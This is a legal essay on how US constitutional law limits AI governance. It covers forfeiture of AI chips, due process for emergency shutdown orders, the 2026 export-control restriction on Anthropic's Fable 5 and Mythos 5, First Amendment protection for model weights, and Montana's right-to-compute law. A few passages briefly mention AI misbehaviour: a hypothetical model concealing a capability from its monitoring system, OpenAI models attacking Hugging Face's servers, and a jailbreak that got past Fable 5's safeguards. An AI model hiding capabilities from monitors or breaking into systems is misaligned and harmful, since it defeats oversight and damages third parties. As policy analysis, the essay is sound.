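The state doesn't have to compensate owners for forfeited property, because it takes the property on account of an offence. The main limit on forfeiture is the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the government sought Richard Austin's mobile home and car-repair shop after he sold two grams of cocaine. The Supreme Court held that the ban covers civil forfeiture, in which the government sues the property itself, if the forfeiture is at least partly a punishment.

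The Supreme Court set the test for excessive fines in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly abroad with $357,144 in cash that he had not reported. The money was lawful, he was taking it to repay a debt, and the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000. Five justices held that taking it all would be "grossly disproportional to the gravity" of the offence. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) extended the ban on excessive fines to the states. Indiana had seized Tyson Timbs's $42,000 Land Rover after he used it in a drug sale, for which the maximum fine was $10,000. Indiana's courts eventually ruled for him.

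A hypothetical example shows how the test might apply to AI. None of the laws in the first three rows of the table contains a forfeiture clause, so suppose Congress added one. Suppose also that the example data centre's 30,000 chips cost $30,000 each, or $900 million in all, and that someone used them for an unlawful 39-day run.

| Assumed maximum penalty | Total for the offence | Value of the chips, as a multiple |
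|---|---|---|
| $2 million a day (Kill Switch Act, ordinary violation) | $78 million | 11.5 |
| $10 million a day (FRONTIER Act, heaviest penalty) | $390 million | 2.3 |
| $20 million a day (Kill Switch Act, defying an order) | $780 million | 1.2 |
| Twice the value of the transaction (existing export law, if someone smuggled the chips) | $1.8 billion | 0.5 |

The multiple was about 4 in *Timbs* and 71 in *Bajakajian*, so seizing the whole cluster would be legally risky for the government after an ordinary violation of the Kill Switch Act, but not after smuggling. The multiple does not settle a case by itself. Bajakajian's would have been only 1.4 if measured against the $250,000 maximum fine in the statute, but the majority gave more weight to the sentencing guidelines and to the little harm he had done. A developer that trained an otherwise lawful model and failed to register it closely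 resembles Bajakajian, unlike one that hid the run because it was building a banned weapon.

The data centre's owner might also have known nothing about the run, since it only rents out the chips. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Court let the state take a car that a woman owned jointly with her husband, who had used it with a prostitute without her knowledge. Congress has since protected innocent owners in most federal civil forfeitures, though not in customs cases. It would be better for a forfeiture clause to cover only the proceeds of the offence. At $2 per chip-hour, the owner earned about $56 million in rent from the run, less than any of the penalties in the table.

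Federal officials already seize AI chips in smuggling cases. In late 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that officials had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash in Operation Gatekeeper. A Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and two other businessmen were in custody. In a separate case, prosecutors allege that a group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China without licences between October 2024 and January 2025 and received over $3.89 million from China. Agents stopped two more shipments. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the government will seek forfeiture of 50 H200 chips in that case. Neither seizure nor a request for forfeiture transfers ownership, which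 requires a further legal step.

Chip-smuggling cases are much easier for the government than a domestic shutdown would be. The chips are the goods that the defendants allegedly tried to export, so their link to the offence is obvious. Courts have also long treated the forfeiture of smuggled goods as a customs remedy rather than a punishment, so the ban on excessive fines may not apply. Forfeiting model weights would be harder because the company could give the government a copy and keep its own, so the order would also have to make the company delete every other copy.

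### When can the hearing come afterwards?

The Fifth Amendment also forbids depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to be heard beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits before giving him a full hearing. The Supreme Court allowed it after weighing three things:

- how much the private interest matters to the person losing it
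- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure

Officials can seize property before a hearing when waiting would be dangerous. In 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a warehouse so they could destroy it as rotten. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Court held that the city owed the company no hearing beforehand, because the company could sue later and win damages if the poultry had been sound. Misleading claims can also justify seizure before a hearing. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials had made eleven seizures of a food supplement because they thought its sales booklet was misleading, and the Court held that a full hearing in the court case that followed was enough.

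The closest precedent for an AI shutdown order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). Congress had let inspectors halt a surface mine at once if they found an imminent danger to the public or serious environmental harm. The Supreme Court upheld the power, noting that the statute gave inspectors reasonably specific standards and gave mine owners prompt review, including a response within five days to requests for temporary relief.

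The government must meet stricter requirements to seize buildings than to seize movable goods. Police in Alabama seized Halima Culley's car after arresting her son, who was driving it. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), six justices held that the state had to hold a timely forfeiture hearing but not a preliminary one on whether it could keep the car in the meantime. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Court required notice and a hearing before the government seizes real estate, except in an emergency, because real estate cannot be hidden. Officials could therefore probably seize chips without warning if a smuggler was about to ship them, but would normally have to give the owner of a data centre notice and a hearing before seizing the building.

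### The Kill Switch Act's graduated orders

The Kill Switch Act sets out increasingly severe measures, from throttling to disabling a capability, suspending the model and finally shutting it down. Another option is to move users to a backup or an earlier version. A separate clause lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders for action "proportionate" to the incident, and its only examples are stopping the model, cutting off users, suspending accounts and shutting the model down.

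This is weaker than a least-restrictive-means rule. The Secretary must consider the ladder when writing the rules, but the bill does not require an emergency order to start at the bottom or explain why a lower step would fail. A "proportionate" order must fit the incident, but it need not be the least restrictive order that would work. If a model concealed one capability from its monitoring system and harmed nobody, that would be a covered incident, but a total shutdown would look disproportionate. If a model caused $100 million of damage through a single customer's account, a total shutdown might well be proportionate, even though suspending that account would have stopped the harm.

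Judges could read a necessity requirement into "proportionate", as European courts would. An American court is more likely to ask whether the Secretary considered obvious alternatives and gave reasons, which is the ordinary standard for agency decisions. The present text also lets the Secretary act once an incident "has occurred", even if it is over. If Congress wants a stricter limit, it could say that an order must be no more restrictive than necessary to end the danger and must lapse once the danger has ended.

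Under *Mathews*, the case for a prior hearing gets stronger with each step. A company at the bill's revenue floor earns $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day. Throttling that cut its sales by a tenth would cost it about $137,000 a day. A full shutdown would cost it all of that daily revenue and customers who might not return, and could also cut off hospitals or power companies that depend on the model. Preserving the weights, as the bill requires, makes even a full shutdown technically reversible. Emergency action without a hearing is easiest to justify for a pause of a few days at any step, and hardest for a shutdown that lasts months.

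The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. That matches the time limit in *Hodel*, but under the bill silence counts as a refusal, so the company might get no reasons. Because the department that issued the order also handles reconsideration, the first neutral decision-maker would be the federal appeals court in Washington, which the company could petition immediately. The bill does not stop that court from suspending an order while it decides, and the scheme's validity may depend on the court being willing to do so quickly. A company that disobeyed the order would risk penalties of $20 million a day, about fifteen times what the smallest covered company earns from its system each day.

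The poultry owner in the 1908 Chicago case could at least sue for damages. The Kill Switch Act provides none, and the federal government's immunity from suit would block most claims for sales lost to a mistaken order. A hearing held after the order is therefore a weaker remedy than it was in 1908, which strengthens the argument for a short exchange of evidence before the order unless each hour of delay would cause more harm.

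The FRONTIER Act provides a fuller hearing after a provisional order, with the burden on the government, but its definition of imminent risk is broader than the term suggests. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm. Only the risk must be present or impending, so the harm itself may be years away. Courts have accepted orders without hearings because harm was close. An order the Secretary issued without a hearing against a distant harm would satisfy the Act's definition but could still violate due process.

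### What happened to Mythos 5 and Fable 5

*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports his statement that the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict the two models because of their hacking capabilities. The department did use export controls, but the order and its reasons were more unusual than his statement suggests.

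Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and a report of it reached the government. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

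On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two of its models. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a licence before any export, re-export or transfer within a country of either model, to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not order a shutdown. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that it switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. The statement also says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

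The restriction ended in two stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither model needed an export licence any longer. His letter recorded Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (quoted in Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Lutnick's letter and Anthropic's announcement both show that the licence requirement ended completely, although S&P Global (2026) later called the reversal partial. Users got the models back on 1 July.

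The dispute over facts is a good test of the *Mathews* question about mistakes. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed nothing unique, because several weaker models found the same software flaws and every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's side from the former White House adviser David Sacks, who said that the jailbreak amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the government has not published any tests. But Anthropic's fix was a narrow filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. If that was enough on 30 June, an order to add the filter and use the older model in the meantime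 might have been enough on 12 June, and it would have left hundreds of millions of people with the rest of the service.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the June order, because a user's jailbreak isn't by itself a covered incident unless officials treat it as a model pursuing a goal that its developer never intended. The FRONTIER Act might have authorised it, though it is unclear whether Anthropic's main defence would have worked. Under that bill, help with a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which suggests that comparison with rival models matters. But the bill's exclusion for already accessible information covers only information from sources other than AI models of this general kind.

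### Did any statute authorise the order?

In 1952 President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, however urgent the need. A presidential order to shut down an AI model needs a statute for the same reason.

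Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that goods will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The department had regularly sent such "is informed" letters about chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security.

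Each provision fits only part of the order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, including Canadians. The emerging-technology provision is broader but has procedural requirements. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), Lieu, Obernolte and two other House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said the provision requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. That may be true under the regulation, but it does not settle what the statute requires.

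More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. People can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could argue that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, but that is the same kind of laborious reconstruction. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the law best, though a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's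 foreign staff and not its customers.

The major questions doctrine strengthens these objections. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it, and judges are suspicious when the power is new, the statute is old and Congress has considered granting the power separately. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and this suggests its members thought existing law did not. A power to license every foreign user of American cloud software would also be vast. Officials would reply that the order concerned one company for 18 days, but the doctrine applies to the power they claimed, however narrowly they used it.

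The major questions doctrine might still not apply. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that it has no place in national security and foreign affairs, where Congress usually means to give presidents broad discretion. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that an emergency-powers law did not authorise the president's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. Anthropic's better argument, which does not depend on the doctrine, is that answering a question is not an export under the ordinary meaning of the rules.

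It would have been hard to get a court to rule on the order. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded their powers, but courts rarely accept the second argument. Anthropic did not need to try, because the order ended. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported, but a week later there was little left for a judge to set aside.

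An untested power can still be useful to the government. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing models to officials before release. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed but objected to the practice. A company that complies with such a request gets no hearing or written reasons and has no decision to appeal.

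Courts can check the government's motives when a case reaches them. In August a federal judge called separate Pentagon measures against Anthropic "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), after saying at a hearing that the government's position seemed at odds with the First Amendment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the June export order, which would have given Anthropic some evidence for a similar claim against that order. But the August ruling did not concern export controls, and a bad motive is much harder to prove when officials can also point to a real jailbreak.

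In November the Commerce Department published a rule claiming control over remote access, this time to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop foreign companies from renting computing power that they may not buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to expand the bureau's authority and notes that it departs from earlier advice that providing computing power is not an export. The rule still has a better legal basis than the June letter, because it attaches conditions to chips that are physically shipped abroad, which Congress plainly lets the department control. But it also removed the only listed export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so the department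 has given up its clearest claim to control the part of a model that can be exported.

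## Does free speech law protect models from licensing and inspection?

In the 1990s, American officials required a licence to export encryption software, much as the Commerce Department did for Anthropic's models in June 2026. A mathematician sued, and most of the judges who heard his case agreed that the rule censored him. AI developers could bring a similar claim. If a model is speech, a licence to train or release it may be a prior restraint, a rule that blocks expression before it occurs, which courts presume is unconstitutional. A judge might also apply strict scrutiny and make the government prove that no milder rule would work as well. If a model is not speech, a licence is ordinary economic regulation, which courts almost always uphold.

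The Supreme Court has never decided whether software, model weights or chatbot answers are speech. Lower-court rulings suggest that the First Amendment will help developers most against officials who decide what a model may say or whether anyone may publish it, and hardly at all against inspectors who count chips.

### Encryption code in court

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that his source code was speech, because cryptographers read each other's code much as mathematicians read equations. They found the licensing rules unconstitutional because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and offered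 no meaningful court review.

The decision is not binding precedent because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The government then loosened its export rules, and the rehearing never took place.

Two later decisions still stand. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned an Ohio law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected but said that courts must also consider what the code can do. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a hacker magazine that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, even in the form that a computer runs, but still upheld an order against posting it. Because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed, the court applied intermediate scrutiny and did not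 require the least restrictive remedy.

An AI company could therefore persuade a court that its code is speech and still lose the case.

### Are model weights speech?

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably covers the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the most advanced AI, so this conclusion goes against his employer's interest. Mark and Scher think weights are probably unprotected, because nobody debates trillions of numbers one by one and the numbers instruct a machine. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) draws the same line between code that people use to exchange ideas and weights that only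 machines read.

Mark and Scher support this by comparing weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. But the panel expressed no opinion on object code because the case concerned source code, and the judges in *Corley* were willing to treat both source and object code as speech. The comparison gives the government a better argument that protection for weights is weak than that it doesn't exist.

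Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that model weights deserve more protection than algorithms. He considers algorithms mostly instructions, which deserve only intermediate scrutiny, while a language model's weights are data representing a huge body of speech that its developers selected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's curation of other people's posts as expressive, and Paradis thinks the same reasoning applies to curating training data. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, for example, would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He argues that weights can represent speech even though people can't read them directly, as the marks on a CD do.

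Unlike a CD, which plays back the song the musician recorded, a model gives millions of users contradictory answers that its developer never considered. Paradis accepts this difference and replies that the Supreme Court has never limited protection to speech with a definite message, since it protects music. He is right that unreadability cannot settle the question, but his argument mainly protects the choice of training data, which a compute threshold does not restrict. A limit of 10^26 operations would apply equally to the Fox model and the MSNBC model. A rule about model size resembles the New York rule in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), which controlled the volume of concerts in Central Park. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to that rule, although music is fully protected.

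Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, goes further and says that weights generally express nothing. That side gained some support in August 2026, when Judge Edward Davila refused to block a California law restricting addictive social media feeds for minors. According to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* (2026), he compared the feeds to a mirror of users' own interests and held that they were not the platforms' speech. Language models do more than reflect their users, so the ruling is only a partial guide.

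Limits on training raise a slightly different problem, because a law can restrict speech by restricting the materials used to produce it. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* discusses a hypothetical ban on models above a certain size, which supporters would defend as a rule about computation, not expression. Two older cases suggest when that defence could succeed or fail. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), it let officials close a bookshop that was being used for prostitution, because the law applied to any building used that way. A threshold covering every large training run, including models of proteins or the weather, is closer to the bookshop case, while one covering only chatbots looks more like the newspaper tax.

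### Chatbots in court since 2025

The first ruling on chatbot output came from a lawsuit by the mother of a teenage boy who killed himself after talking to a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. Its developer, Character Technologies, compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court has protected. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025 (Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, 2025). She was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech group FIRE, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The case later settled, so it produced no definitive answer (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026).

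Many more cases are coming. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University urged a federal court to reject OpenAI's First Amendment defence. OpenAI has a useful precedent from 1991, when the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a publisher liable after a mushroom guide led two readers to eat a poisonous species.

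Developers' strongest argument is based on readers' rights. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) starts from the right to receive information, which does not require a human speaker with rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans who wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad by post. The law professor Peter Salib argues, by contrast, that the output of a complex model is nobody's protected speech. Mark and Scher take a middle position, comparing a model to a tool. In their view, the model has no rights, but someone who uses it to write a leaflet is speaking.

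The tool theory fits leaflets but not a model that breaks into another company's servers. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, nobody was reading their output for information. Even FIRE, which defends chatbot speech, accepts that the First Amendment may apply differently to an agent that takes actions than to one that answers questions. An order to stop the break-ins would mainly restrict conduct, but shutting down the whole model would also cut off everyone using it to read and write.

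### Why two 2025 rulings favour milder scrutiny

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that made TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app, which about 170 million Americans used, or lose the American market. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because one of Congress's reasons for the law, stopping China from collecting Americans' data, had nothing to do with what anyone said on the app. TikTok suggested milder measures, such as disclosure rules and limits on data sharing. The Court said Congress did not have to choose the least restrictive option and could act on reasonable predictions about what China might do.

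Lawmakers could defend a compute threshold or a security standard in the same way, as a response to what models can do. They would have to rely on prediction, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet. But the justices stressed that their ruling was narrow, and it depended on a foreign adversary's control of TikTok, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

Five months later the Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Texas case on age checks for pornographic websites. Six justices reasoned that Texas may keep such material from children, that this power includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is therefore incidental. A rule requiring providers to verify customers before giving them access to a model's hacking capabilities would be similar, but the decision would support it less strongly. Texas could forbid the sites to show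 that material to children, whereas the government has no such general power over technical information, such as the contents of a chemistry textbook.

Some AI rules depend on content, such as a licence granted only if a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen. Mark and Scher concede that a court might apply strict scrutiny to such a test, but think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups even peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison fits a model that directly helps a terrorist better than a file published to the whole world, because the majority in *Holder* stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech.

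### What a licensing procedure must contain

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), and required three safeguards when officials review speech in advance:

1. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The exhibitor need not sue.
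2. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief and must only preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must decide promptly.

Other cases also require the law to give officials clear standards. The justices have enforced the time limits strictly. In 1968 they rejected a Chicago film-licensing system that could take 50 to 57 days before any case reached a judge. In 1971 they upheld a customs law on obscene imports by interpreting it to give officials 14 days to start a case and the court 60 days to finish it.

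The AI bills would do badly on this test. Under the superintelligence ban, nobody could train a covered model until a new department had staff and rules, and the bill sets no limit on that wait. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the company would have to bring the court case itself. The June letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, so a court could hardly have checked the decision against any standard. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) describes a newer de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had not published the system's framework, and it was unclear which models it covered.

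A content-neutral licence does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for gatherings of more than 50 people without those safeguards, since officials never examined what the speakers would say. The Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling when they conclude that a content-neutral AI licence would need no procedural safeguards at all.

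Mark and Scher call approval of models an administrative prior restraint, which is defensible if the procedure is sound. A licence that covers the security of weights, the number of chips and a working off-switch is much like a permit to hold an event in a park. If officials grade a model's answers about politics, they are acting like Maryland's film censors. Tests for help with biological weapons fall in between. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Those protections would add little burden, because only a few companies train models large enough to need a licence and officials would rarely have to defend a refusal in court.

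Secrecy orders on AI research are much harder to justify. Mark and Scher regard them as a classic prior restraint, like the order the Nixon administration sought to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused that order in 1971, and Justice Potter Stewart said the government could block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar details. A research paper on more efficient training is many steps from any disaster, so the government would probably lose if it defended a secrecy order in court.

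### Reports and risk assessments

Free speech law also protects people from being forced to speak, which affects laws that require reports. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let the state require him to mention the costs. The state may require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's aim and not too burdensome.

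Two cases limit this lenient test. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), five justices blocked a California law that required pregnancy centres opposed to abortion to post notices about state-funded abortions, partly because the notices did not concern the centres' own services. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California probably could not require social media companies to report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny because it thought the reports would reveal the companies' opinions on contested topics. It suggested that the state could instead have asked only whether a company moderated each category.

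Lu applies these rules to cloud providers. She expects courts to uphold a duty to report customers' names, IP addresses and compute totals, because these are facts that providers already record. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, is different. The provider would have to guess, and customers' encryption could make even guessing difficult.

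The FRONTIER Act's published plans for managing catastrophic risk fall between these two examples. A developer could argue that the likelihood of a catastrophe is as contested as the definition of hate speech. The government would answer that the plan describes the company's own product and precautions, not its opinion of other people's posts, and that *Zauderer* allows this kind of required disclosure. The government has the better argument if the law requires a company to report what it does, but its argument is weaker if the company must endorse an official estimate of the danger.

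A current case may clarify the rules. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, claiming that the law compels speech and would make it lose trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), and xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Sokhansanj (2026) calls the statute modest on its face in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. If xAI defeated even this requirement, the more detailed risk reports in the federal bills would be much harder to defend in court.

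### Can the state make a provider write decryption tools?

A cloud provider ordered to report what its customers are training would first have to build a way past their encryption. Lu argues that such an order would be compelled speech. She starts from *Bernstein* and *Junger*, which treated encryption code as expressive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also promise their customers privacy, and she regards their security software as part of that message. An order to write a backdoor would make them express the government's view instead, and would face strict scrutiny. It would probably fail that test, because it would expose every customer's data to catch a few, who could encrypt their work separately or split it among providers.

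No court has settled the question. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI bypass the security of an iPhone used by a mass shooter. Apple objected that writing the software would be compelled speech, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the court ruled on the objection.

Several objections weaken Lu's argument. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code, whereas a decryption tool has no readers, and some commentators think the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected law schools' claim that hosting military recruiters and sending emails on their behalf was compelled speech, because any speech was incidental to a rule about conduct. Since 1994, federal law has required phone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps. Lu replies that a backdoor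 would turn providers into hypocrites. But any provider could tell its customers that the law now required one, and many ordinary regulations make a company withdraw something it has promised. Her Fourth Amendment argument against reading customers' files is much stronger.

### Which enforcement powers does the First Amendment reach?

Free speech law could restrict the seizure of weights in ways it would not restrict the seizure of chips. Police may normally take contraband on probable cause, but in *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989) the Supreme Court held that they may not clear a bookshop's shelves before a hearing on whether the books are obscene. In *Heller v. New York* (1973), it let them take a single copy of a film as evidence under a warrant. If weights are speech, officials could probably copy them for testing with a proper warrant, but would need a prompt hearing before they stopped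 everyone from using the model.

| Power | Effect of the First Amendment |
|---|---|
| Counting chips, entering data centres, measuring electricity use | Almost none |
| Reporting customers' names and compute totals | Very little |
| Requiring secure storage of weights and a working off-switch | Little; intermediate scrutiny at most |
| Copying weights for testing | A specific warrant, if weights are speech |
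| Publishing risk assessments | May rule out questions that demand opinions |
| Shutting down a model that attacked other systems | Little for a short pause, more for a long one |
| Banning the publication of open weights | Uncertain; the government must at least show a close fit |
| Licensing that depends on a model's answers | *Freedman* safeguards, and possibly strict scrutiny |
| Classifying research papers | Probably blocks it |

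Open weights are the most uncertain case because a developer who posts them resembles Bernstein more than a company that rents out access does. People download the files to study and change them as well as to run them. But publication cannot be undone, and a recipient can remove the safeguards. Under *Corley*, a ban on publishing weights with a demonstrated dangerous capability would probably survive, but a ban on publishing weights above a compute threshold would need better evidence that compute predicts danger.

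Officials can also violate the First Amendment by using a power that does not normally affect speech to punish a critic. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressured insurers to drop it because of its advocacy. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) calls the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic unconstitutional, and a federal judge has ruled against those measures. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that few clear rules limit the government's power to sanction AI companies. A law that inspected every large data centre on a fixed schedule would leave officials little room to single out a critic.

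## What do right-to-compute laws add?

States can protect computing by statute where the First Amendment does not. Montana did so in April 2025 with its Right to Compute Act, which requires state and local governments to justify restrictions on computing under a test that closely resembles strict scrutiny. The first known lawsuit under the Act began in November 2026 and is still undecided, so for now the law's meaning depends on its text.

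### One sentence and its definitions

Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican who had earlier sponsored a law protecting Bitcoin miners, introduced Montana's right-to-compute bill as SB 212. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The law's main rule, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is that government actions restricting people's ability to own or use computational resources "for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

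The Act defines computational resources and government actions broadly. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, digital or analog, so the Act covers both chips and model weights. Government actions include laws, ordinances, permits, tests and conditions that restrict the ordinary use of these resources by an owner "or invitees", which probably covers a developer renting chips in someone else's data centre.

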